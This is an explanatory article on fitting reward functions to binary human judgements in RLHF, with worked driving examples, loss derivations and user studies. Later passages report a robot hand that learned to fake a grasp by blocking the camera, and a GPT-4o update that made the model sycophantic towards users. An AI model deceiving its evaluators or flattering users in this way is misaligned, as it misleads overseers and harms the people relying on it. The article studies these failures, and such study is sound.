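# Learning a reward function from binary human judgements: fitting it, asking about it, and the difficulty of many constraints

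## An agent without a reward function and an expert who judges it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent is a program that acts step by step in some environment, and reward is a number it receives after each step. Normally a programmer writes the function that computes the reward. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that function, but people can watch the agent and tell good behaviour from bad. In learning from binary human judgements, a person, here called the expert whether or not they have special training, watches recordings of the agent and gives one-bit answers, such as "the left clip is better" or "this run was unsafe". A learning algorithm fits a reward function to these answers, and the agent trains on the fitted function instead of a hand-written one. Researchers have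 used the method on simulated robots, Atari video games and language models, where it is mostly known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### The basic terms, with a car as the example

Take a simulated car that should arrive quickly, keep its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. The simulation advances in steps, say ten per second. At each step the car is in a *state* $s$, which consists of its position on the road, its speed and the gap to the vehicle in front. The agent responds with an *action* $a$, a steering angle and some amount of throttle or brake. Its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule behind the choice: for every state, a probability for each possible action. One whole drive leaves behind a *trajectory*,

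$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_T, a_T),$$

and a short stretch of it, perhaps a second or two, is a *segment*. A *reward function* $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to each state and action, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t).$$

Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, but the car example works the same without one. Because traffic varies, one policy can produce many different drives. Training therefore aims for the highest *expected* return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$.

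The obvious reward function for the car looks quick to write. It is a weighted sum that adds points for each metre of progress, subtracts some for straying from the lane centre or being close to the car ahead, and subtracts many for a collision.

### Why the function is hard to write

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) evaluated published examples of such functions. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information to compute returns. For each of the nine, they compared the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return of a car that stays parked. The car that crashes had the higher return under seven of the nine reward functions.

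A little arithmetic shows how that comes about. Say the trip is 1,000 metres long, each metre earns one point and a collision costs 200. The car that crashes halfway ends with 500 − 200 = 300 points, the parked car with 0. A penalty of 600 puts the two in the right order, since the crash now comes to −100. Risk is still badly priced, though. A completed trip earns 1,000 points, so a policy that completes one trip in eleven and crashes on the other ten has an expected return of exactly zero, and any policy slightly better than that beats staying parked. For the break-even point to lie at one crash per 100,000 completed trips, the penalty has to be about 100 million points. When Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even points of the nine published functions, none of them demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine belonged to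 a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard.)

Designers keep the penalty low because an agent that has barely begun to learn crashes all the time, and under a realistic penalty it may learn, correctly, that staying parked is best. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. In practice, people tune by hand. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had written down a linear function and then changed its weights or terms until the trained car looked satisfactory. These weights may suit only the algorithm, length of training and simulated town they were tuned for, and nobody knows how well they will work elsewhere.

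The lane term has a different defect. It rewards staying near the lane centre, which is a rule of thumb for driving well and not a goal in itself, and 13 of the 19 publications rewarded some such rule of thumb. Knox and colleagues quote the developers of one racing agent, who admitted that it missed the best trajectories partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track, which its reward function encouraged. On a road, the same term penalises swerving around a pedestrian. Leaving terms out is no safer, because without a term for passenger comfort, the car will brake and accelerate violently whenever that increases its reward from the other terms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that driving depends on the region, the weather and the surroundings, so a single set of weights may not work everywhere. Some of the wishes, such as a minimum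 distance, could instead be constraints, which are limits that hold regardless of the reward from other terms.

### Why a person cannot score every step

Nobody had to assign numbers in the test with the crashed car and the parked car, because everyone agrees on which drive is better. Knox and colleagues note that people have trouble scoring trajectories consistently but can sometimes judge very easily that one is better than another. This suggests letting a person supply the reward.

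The most literal way to do so is to have someone watch the car and enter a number after each step, but this would take far too long. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that modern systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A thousand hours at ten steps per second makes 36 million steps, and a person who took three seconds over each would need 30,000 hours, or about fifteen working years. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, also found that at several steps per second a trainer can no longer respond to one step before the next arrives. They suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same manoeuvre might be praised early in training but not later.

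The expert can judge only a tiny sample of what the agent does, and the fitted reward function extends those judgements to the rest. Christiano and colleagues asked for feedback on less than one per cent of their agents' interactions with the environment.

### Three processes that run side by side

Their algorithm keeps two things in memory, a policy $\pi$ and a fitted reward function $\hat r$ (the hat marks an estimate). Three processes update them:

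1. The agent acts. It drives, records its trajectories, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts $\pi$ to raise the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$.
2. Some of the behaviour goes to the expert. A selection rule picks segments from the recorded trajectories, and each query asks the expert for one judgement, for instance which of two clips is better.
3. A supervised learning algorithm refits $\hat r$ to all the answers so far.

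The driving process sends trajectories to the expert, the expert's answers go to the refitting process, and the refitting process sends new parameters of $\hat r$ back to the driving process. None of the processes waits for the others, so the car keeps practising on the current $\hat r$ while the expert is away.

In the car example, the loop might start with a random policy that weaves the car off the road. The expert compares pairs of clips and prefers the one in which the car stays on the road longer. After a few dozen answers, $\hat r$ gives higher values to states on the road, and the car learns to stay there. Now it drives fast and straight, and comes up close behind other vehicles. No earlier clip has shown that situation, so whatever $\hat r$ predicts there is a guess. The expert then compares new clips of tailgating and prefers the ones in which the car hangs back, so the next refit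 gives low values to states close behind another vehicle.

The example also shows why the processes have to overlap. Answers about a beginner's driving give little information about the states that a better driver reaches, and training a better driver requires a usable reward function. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their answers at the beginning of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies. Because of the overlap, the reward function changes while the agent is learning to maximise it, so they preferred reinforcement learning algorithms that can cope with such changes.

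*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes practical advantages of keeping the reward function separate from the policy. Developers can test the fitted function by itself with the standard tools of supervised learning, and the agent can learn from the many drives that no expert saw. The survey also describes a persistent concern that an agent that maximises a model of human approval may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. For example, if the clips show the car from above, the expert cannot feel how hard it brakes and may approve drives with harsh braking.

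Two other approaches are easy to confuse with fitting a reward function to human judgements. Inverse reinforcement learning also fits a reward function, but it uses demonstrations, so someone must be able to perform the task well and must drive the way they want the machine to drive. The other approach uses each human signal directly as the reward. It needs no fitted function, but the agent can learn only while someone is watching.

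### From button presses to language models

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had already named driving, which has several goals at once, as a case where a reward function is hard to define. Their trainer watched an agent play Tetris and gave positive or negative signals, which the agent learned to predict. It then chose the action it predicted would get the most immediate approval, without adding up future rewards, on the assumption that the trainer had already considered the long-term consequences. By its third game the agent cleared about 66 lines, while the best of the self-taught programs in the comparison had managed five. Over thousands of games, however, some of those programs learned to clear hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the TAMER agent reached.

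Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form of the method to 2011, when Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues proposed learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. Akrour's group was thinking of robot swarms, where the goal is set for the whole swarm, so nobody knows what reward an individual robot should get or can demonstrate what it should do. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a cycle in which the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks the new trajectory against the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and looks for a better policy. The linear model described a trajectory by the share of time spent in each sensor-and-motor situation and gave each situation a weight. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small simulated problems, getting a car up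 a hill and planning a course of cancer treatment.

Judging a whole trajectory takes time. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (also 2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed an expert pairs of short runs from the same starting state and asked which was better. The agent chose its own queries. From the answers they inferred a hidden target policy, whereas later work infers a reward function. Their expert was a program that knew the target policy, so the experiments tested the inference but not how well people could answer the queries.

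In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) studied the problem on a real robot that learned to grasp objects. The robot learned its policy and reward function together, and asked the expert only when its reward model was too uncertain about an outcome. The expert gave numerical ratings because a ranking of two attempts conveys only one bit. The work is closely related to learning from binary judgements, and later methods for deciding when to ask build directly on it.

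All these systems worked on small problems or used features chosen by hand. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks instead of hand-chosen features, and clips of one or two seconds instead of whole trajectories. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

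Researchers then applied this approach to language models, and the name RLHF came into use. In this setting, the state is the user's request together with the text written so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and the trajectory is the finished reply. The expert reads two replies and picks one. The names are used loosely. Christiano and colleagues called their method preference-based reinforcement learning, but authors now cite their paper as a founding work of RLHF.

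Whether the agent is a car or a chatbot, anyone using this method has to answer the same three questions. The first is how to turn a list of binary judgements into a reward for every state and action, including those no expert has judged. The second is what to show the expert and when, since the expert will see almost none of the agent's behaviour. The third is how exact the fit can be, especially when the expert wants the car to respect many constraints as well as arrive quickly.

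## What a binary judgement says

An algorithm can learn different things from a one-bit answer depending on which question the expert answered. In the car example, the expert can make a *comparison* by picking the better of two drives, or give a *verdict* by calling a single drive good or bad. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) represents a verdict as −1 or 1 assigned to one segment, and a comparison as one of three signs between two segments: better, worse or equal.

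### An order without a zero, a threshold without an order

Suppose the expert's unwritten reward function gives three drives returns of 5, 3 and −2. Enough comparisons will reveal the order of the drives, but the order would be the same if the returns were 105, 103 and 98, or if all three drives were terrible and the returns were −95, −97 and −102. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that comparisons identify only differences in reward. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that in practice an expert who sees two bad clips can at best call them equal, and cannot tell the algorithm that both are bad.

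The missing zero matters when the car can influence how long a drive lasts. Subtracting one point from every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. But if every step now earns a negative reward, the car may do best by ending the drive as soon as it can, even by crashing.

When the expert calls a drive good, the algorithm learns that its return lies above the expert's threshold, which serves as the zero point for returns. If the expert calls fifty drives good, the algorithm learns nothing about which of them is best. Verdicts also carry little information when they are predictable. If 19 out of 20 drives by a beginner are bad, a verdict conveys 0.29 bits on average, compared with one bit if good and bad drives were equally likely. A comparison of two bad drives can still show which is less bad. The threshold may also move, since Knox and Stone suspected that trainers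 raise their standards over time. This affects comparisons less, because the expert judges both clips by the same day's standard.

One model can handle both comparisons and binary judgements. A binary judgement can be treated as a comparison with a borderline trajectory, one the expert would find just acceptable. Calling a trajectory good then means preferring it to the borderline one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, apply this idea to safety. They fit a cost function, which measures how much each state and action adds to the danger, and set the total cost of the borderline trajectory to zero, so a trajectory with a negative total counts as safe. For every pair of trajectories, they collect one comparison and two binary judgements, and use the same formula to learn about the cost function from all three.

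*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) also derives both verdicts and comparisons from one hidden value per item, in the simpler problem of picking the best items from a list. It suggests using mostly verdicts in the early rounds, to identify roughly which items are good, and mostly comparisons later, to rank the good ones.

### From a gap in return to a probability

Experts contradict each other and sometimes themselves, so the algorithm needs a response model, which gives the probability of each answer for a given true reward. The usual one for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. For two segments $A$ and $B$, with $G$ the sum of the rewards over a segment, it reads

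$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}},$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the expert prefers $A$. For a verdict, the return $b$ of the borderline trajectory takes the place of $G(B)$. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other.

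The model assumes that rewards add up over time and that a metre of progress counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end. An expert who judges a drive by its worst moment violates the first assumption. For that expert, one near miss outweighs any amount of smooth driving, and no sum of separate step rewards reproduces that rule exactly.

The model also assumes that only the gap between the two sums matters and that errors grow rarer as the gap widens. With a gap of 1, the expert picks the better clip with probability 0.731. With a gap of 10, they should err only once in about 22,000 comparisons. Real people press the wrong key or look away more often than that, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the expert answers at random. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the corrected probability is

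$$P'(A \succ B) = 0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.05.$$

| Gap in return | Plain model | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 |

No gap can push the corrected probability above 0.95. A wrong answer about an obvious pair now has a one-in-twenty chance, so a single slip can distort the fitted reward function far less. Li and colleagues find that the model also underestimates safety costs when a few trajectories are far worse than the rest, and the correction does not fix this.

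A gap of 1 has meaning only relative to this noise. If an expert becomes more consistent, the change can only appear in the model as larger gaps. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed on 71.4% of the pairs on average. Under the simplifying assumptions that all pairs have the same gap and that the experts err independently, each expert picks the better report about 83% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72), which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6.

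The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels. Under the same simple assumptions, this bound is too low, because a model that always picked the better report would match each expert 83% of the time, more often than the experts match each other.

### Ties, pairs nobody can compare, and the length of a clip

Christiano and colleagues allowed two exceptions to the binary judgement. Besides preferring one clip, the expert could call the two equally good or say that they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded a preference as a weight of 1 on the chosen clip and a tie as a weight of one half on each, and left pairs that the expert could not compare out of the database. The algorithm can still learn from a tie that the two clips have similar returns, and Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not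 too common.

Other researchers handle ties differently. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) drops every comparison that its model predicts to be a tie, because its training method needs a strict preference. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), on synthetic speech in Indian languages, replaces the tie with two answers, "both good" and "both bad". Listeners can thus say whether tied samples are good or bad, which the experts of Kharyal and colleagues could not. However, the speech study fits the answers with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which has no term for this distinction.

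The longer the clip, the more behaviour one answer covers. Christiano and colleagues found longer clips significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. The car example shows why they help less per frame. If a twenty-second clip contains a neat overtaking manoeuvre and some tailgating, the expert gives one bit for both, and the algorithm has to infer from other clips which part led to that answer.

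Very short clips also waste the expert's time, because people need a while to understand what is going on. Above a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length, and Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in that range. These lasted one to two seconds, and answers took three to five seconds on average. Single frames, which they tried only on the simulated robots, would have required many more comparisons for the same result. In the Atari games, people often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of Q*bert, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game were too confusing to judge.

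### Comparisons against scores

An expert could also give each clip a number, which would carry more than one bit. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robots. They reported this as an impression, without measuring it. They did test both kinds of answer with a synthetic oracle, a program that answers in the expert's place from the true reward. It gave either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, fitting the comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of answer was consistently better.

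Later studies tested people directly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each category. Each expert both scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, where 1 means identical rankings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as scores, but comparisons still produced more agreement when Zhao and colleagues equalised the numbers. The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

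The same study shows the effect of the missing zero. Zhao and colleagues used two methods to turn the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. When they anchored both methods to paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, the results differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without the anchors.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. For some tasks the lawyers compared documents in pairs, and for others they scored each document against a list of criteria. They picked the document of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. The scores put a pair in the intended order only 54.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Each scoring typically took 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for a comparison. When all the judgements on a task were combined,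 the rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rankings from scores.

Length explains part of this success, because the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer in 300 further pairs, had lawyers judge them, and estimated that about 66% of the advantage over guessing was associated with length. This need not be a bias, since longer legal analysis may be better. But a reward function fitted to such answers cannot separate length from quality, and an agent that maximises it may just learn to write more. The lawyers' long checklists are also a poor stand-in for a quick "good" or "bad", so the result is weak evidence against verdicts.

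Kharyal and colleagues argue for simple ratings such as bad, neutral and good, and cite earlier findings that people spend less effort on ratings than on comparisons and succeed more often with them. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which deals with assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants found comparing robot settings very tiring. They had to judge all 153 possible pairs and got through about 41 in half an hour, whereas a questionnaire took them four minutes and free comments in speech or writing took about six. An algorithm that chose its queries would ask about fewer pairs, but 44 seconds per pair is still about ten times as long as Christiano's contractors needed for their short clips.

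Questions that are easier to answer can also produce less useful answers. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten expert users spend 21 minutes comparing plain pairs of behaviours and 21 minutes using a tool for exploring and comparing groups of them. The users found plain pairs easier, but the policies trained on their answers earned an average reward of 648 with pairs and 1,043 with groups. Groups gave the better policy in seven sessions out of ten. With only ten users, this result is at most suggestive.

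The case for comparisons is strongest when the task is to rank items that take time to judge. Even in these studies, setting the zero point still requires some absolute judgement, and a quick verdict is an easy way to get one.

### When the answer differs from what the person wants

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person's answers follow the reward they have in mind, apart from random errors that average out over many answers. Researchers often test this by checking people's answers against a known score, but a mismatch does not always mean that the person was wrong. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's true return shown on screen. For some pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. Their judgements may well have been a better measure of good movement than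 the score.

In the Atari racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' judges rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. This violates the assumption that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards already collected in it. The resulting agent still did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the real score, because random exploration rarely leads to a successful pass.

Other mismatches do harm that more answers of the same kind do not fix. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The people who approved these clips answered sensibly given what the video showed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* uses the case to illustrate how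 an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, a concern that Kaufmann and colleagues also describe. In the response model, the sums are then the returns that the expert believes the two clips have, rather than their true returns. More answers from the same camera would only add to the apparent evidence that the fake grasp is good.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge, so people could see whether the hand was touching the object. This kind of fix works when somebody has already noticed that the view is misleading and knows what information is missing.

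People can also overlook things that are in plain sight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from the fact that nobody can watch every aspect of a task at once. They describe each trajectory by a handful of features, such as the distance to a person or to a laptop, and put the expert's attention into the response model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, [\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)]\big)}.$$

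Here $\phi_l(A)$ is the total of feature $l$ over trajectory $A$, $w_l$ is the weight of that feature in the reward, and $\beta_l$ is how much attention the expert gives it. When $\beta_l = 0$, the feature has no effect on the answer, so the answer gives no information about its weight. The ordinary model assumes that the expert gives every feature the same attention. If the expert in the car example watched only the lane position, an algorithm using the ordinary model would infer that they do not mind tailgating.

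A person's attention is hard to observe, so Merker and colleagues direct it. Before asking a question, the robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks the person to focus on it. In a study with 12 people and a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee mug, these explanations significantly improved the learned reward. Participants also found the queries easier to answer and reported a lower workload. However, the experimenters had told the robot which feature needed attention, which a robot in real use would have to work out first.

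With this method, however, some participants did not know how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others, or would have preferred to balance the features themselves. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few focused queries and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to trade that feature off against the rest.

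*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* models differences between raters instead. For each rater, it estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each possible true preference (one side, the other, or a tie). It estimates these tables together with the true preferences, then condenses each table into a reliability score. This can expose a careless rater among careful ones, but not an error that all raters share, because the only evidence for the true preferences is the raters' own answers. For example, if ten people made the same mistake because they watched the robot hand through the same camera, they would all be scored as reliable.

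The most consequential known case involved verdicts from the users of a chatbot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

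A thumbs-up is a user's immediate verdict on a reply, and it may differ from what the same user would want after a week of following the advice. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The case is limited evidence against such verdicts, because the GPT-4o update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI also wrote that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

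The checks before the launch failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small share of users, and such trials are judged partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts and side-by-side preferences. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. The company's offline evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI launched anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

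OpenAI's remedies rely on signals other than users' verdicts. It announced that it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when trials with users look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. The same post mentions a difficulty that extra tests don't remove, which is that a single default personality cannot suit all of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

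## How a reward function is fitted to the judgements

The algorithm fits a reward function by searching for the one that makes the human answers most probable under the response model.

### From the response model to a loss

Let $\hat G(A)$ be the sum of the fitted rewards over segment $A$, and let $d = \hat G(A) - \hat G(B)$ be the predicted gap between two segments. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expert picks $A$ with probability $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ and $B$ with probability $\sigma(-d)$. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole list is the product of the single probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign makes the best fit the one with the lowest value. The result is the cross-entropy loss, which Christiano and colleagues minimised:

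$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \big[\mu_A \log \sigma(d) + \mu_B \log \sigma(-d)\big].$$

The weights $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ record the answer as before, with one half each for a tie.

Suppose the fitted function predicts a gap of 1 in favour of $A$. If the expert also picks $A$, the comparison adds $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$ to the loss. If the expert picks $B$, it adds $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$. A function that predicts no gap has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$ either way, so a function with an average loss of 0.693 or more on new comparisons predicts no better than a coin flip.

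Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the slope of the loss determines how hard each comparison pushes on the gap. The push equals the probability that the model had assigned to the answer the expert did not give. At a gap of 1, an answer that agrees with the model widens the gap with a push of 0.269, and an answer that disagrees narrows it with a push of 0.731. A tie averages the two and narrows the gap with a push of 0.231. At a gap of 5, an answer that agrees has a push of only 0.007, so comparisons that the function already predicts well hardly affect it.

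Allowing for random answers also changes the pushes. If the expert contradicts a predicted gap of 10, the push is almost 1 under the plain model. With a 10% chance of random answers, it falls below 0.001, because under that model such an answer is almost certainly random. But the push is just as small when the expert is right and the fitted function is badly wrong, so a large error can take a long time to disappear.

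The algorithm cannot move the gap directly. It changes the parameters $\theta$ of the reward function, which may be a handful of weights or a whole neural network. For a comparison in which the expert preferred $A$, one gradient step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\Big[\sum_{t \in A} \nabla_\theta \hat r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} \nabla_\theta \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

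where $\eta$ is the step size. The bracket gives the direction in parameter space that raises the rewards in $A$ and lowers those in $B$, and the factor before it is the push.

### Four comparisons of the car

Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward function is a weighted sum of features, fitting it becomes a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two clips' features. For example, the car's reward function might have two features, progress in tens of metres and seconds spent too close to the car ahead. The expert compares three pairs of two-second clips.

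| | Preferred clip | Rejected clip | Difference in (progress, tailgating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m, no tailgating | 30 m, no tailgating | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 30 m, no tailgating | 40 m, 1 s of tailgating | (−1, −1) |
| 3 | 50 m, 1 s of tailgating | 30 m, no tailgating | (2, 1) |

Both weights start at zero, so every gap is 0 and every push is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first step adds half of each difference to the weights, which makes them 1 and 0. Further steps give these values:

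| Steps | Weight on progress | Weight on tailgating | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.78 | −0.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 1.11 | −0.87 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.21 | −1.23 | 1.21 |

After one step, the function rewards only progress and gets the second comparison wrong. That comparison therefore has the largest influence on the next step (0.731), which gives tailgating a negative weight. After four steps, the function predicts all three answers correctly, although the gap in the second comparison is only 0.015.

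If the expert made no mistakes, the second answer shows that the penalty for a second of tailgating is larger than the reward for ten metres of progress, and the third shows that it is smaller than the reward for twenty. No single answer could have determined either weight. Any feature with the same value in both clips drops out of the difference, so the comparison gives no information about its weight.

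As long as the expert's answers are perfectly consistent, the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. Weights of 10 and −15 predict the same three answers with a loss of only 0.013, and doubling them lowers the loss again. If the expert makes a mistake in a fourth comparison and prefers a clip with 20 metres of progress to one with 30, with no tailgating in either, the loss has a lowest point at weights of about 0.84 and −1.26. With these weights, a second of tailgating cancels out 15 metres of progress. A penalty on large weights would also stop the growth.

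### How one answer spreads over a whole clip

In the car example, somebody had already chosen the right features. A neural network that starts from raw states must learn which moments made one clip better than the other, though the comparison only shows which clip was preferred. Training pushes up the predicted reward equally for every step in the preferred clip and pushes it down equally for every step in the rejected clip, whatever happened in that step.

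The algorithm can still separate good moments from bad ones, because the same content appears in several clips. For example, a car might overtake, tailgate or cruise at each step of a two-step clip. In the first comparison, the expert prefers overtaking followed by tailgating to two steps of cruising. In the second, they prefer two steps of cruising to one of tailgating and one of cruising. All three rewards start at zero. After one gradient step on both answers, with a step size of 1, the reward is 0.5 for overtaking, 0 for tailgating and −0.5 for cruising. After another, the rewards are 0.68, −0.44 and −0.24. Tailgating has lost more from the second answer than it gained from the first, while overtaking has kept its gain.

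The order follows from the answers. The second answer puts cruising above tailgating. In the first, overtaking had to make up for the tailgating and still beat cruising, so it must be worth more than cruising. This works because tailgating also occurs without overtaking. If the two always occurred together, each comparison would change their estimated rewards equally, and no number of such comparisons could separate them.

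Camera images almost never repeat exactly, but a network uses the same parameters for all its predictions. Changing its prediction for one image therefore also changes its predictions for similar images, so clips only need to overlap in what they show.

If people compared single steps, there would be no credit to divide among the steps of a segment. But in *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that longer segments trained a simulated four-legged robot better than single steps did, which they believe is because longer segments provide more context. Other researchers have changed the reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues describe functions that take account of earlier states, for cases where the value of a moment depends on what came before. They also describe a second network that learns how much each state matters to the person's answer.

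### The loss for verdicts

With the return $b$ of the borderline trajectory in place of $\hat G(B)$, the loss for verdicts is

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{A\ \text{good}} \log \sigma\big(\hat G(A) - b\big) - \sum_{A\ \text{bad}} \log \sigma\big(b - \hat G(A)\big).$$

The loss values are the same as for comparisons. If the predicted return is 1 above the threshold, the loss is 0.313 for a verdict of "good" and 1.313 for "bad". The gradient with respect to the predicted reward is again equal at every step of the clip, which causes particular difficulty with "unsafe" labels when there are many constraints.

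The algorithm can set the threshold $b$ to zero or fit it along with the rewards. If it fits $b$ and all clips have the same length, the zero point of the reward is again undetermined, because adding a constant to every step's reward and raising $b$ to match changes no prediction. Fixing $b$ at zero avoids this, but a fit to verdicts then needs examples of both kinds. If the expert has only ever said "good", a function that gives every step a huge reward has almost no loss. Comparisons avoid this particular failure because each one includes a rejected clip.

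In robotics, researchers often fit a classifier that recognises success and use its output as the reward. Lee and colleagues object that this reward captures what a goal state looks like but not how to reach it. For example, a classifier that only recognises a parked car gives no guidance on how to drive to the parking space.

### The system of 2017

For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a small network with two layers of 64 units as the reward function. For Atari, they used a larger network that took the last four screen images as input. A few thousand answers are very little data for such a network, and much of the design guards against the risk that it memorises them without learning what the expert wanted.

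They fitted an ensemble, usually of three networks, each trained on its own resample of the answers, drawn at random with replacement and the same size as the original set. For each network they held out $1/e$ of the answers, about 37%, to check its predictions. A resample also misses about 37% of the answers on average. They also used the networks' disagreement to help choose queries.

They added a penalty on the squares of the network's parameters to the loss, known as $\ell_2$ regularisation. They adjusted its strength during training to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising and the penalty should be stronger, while a ratio close to 1 suggests that the penalty is too strong. In some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

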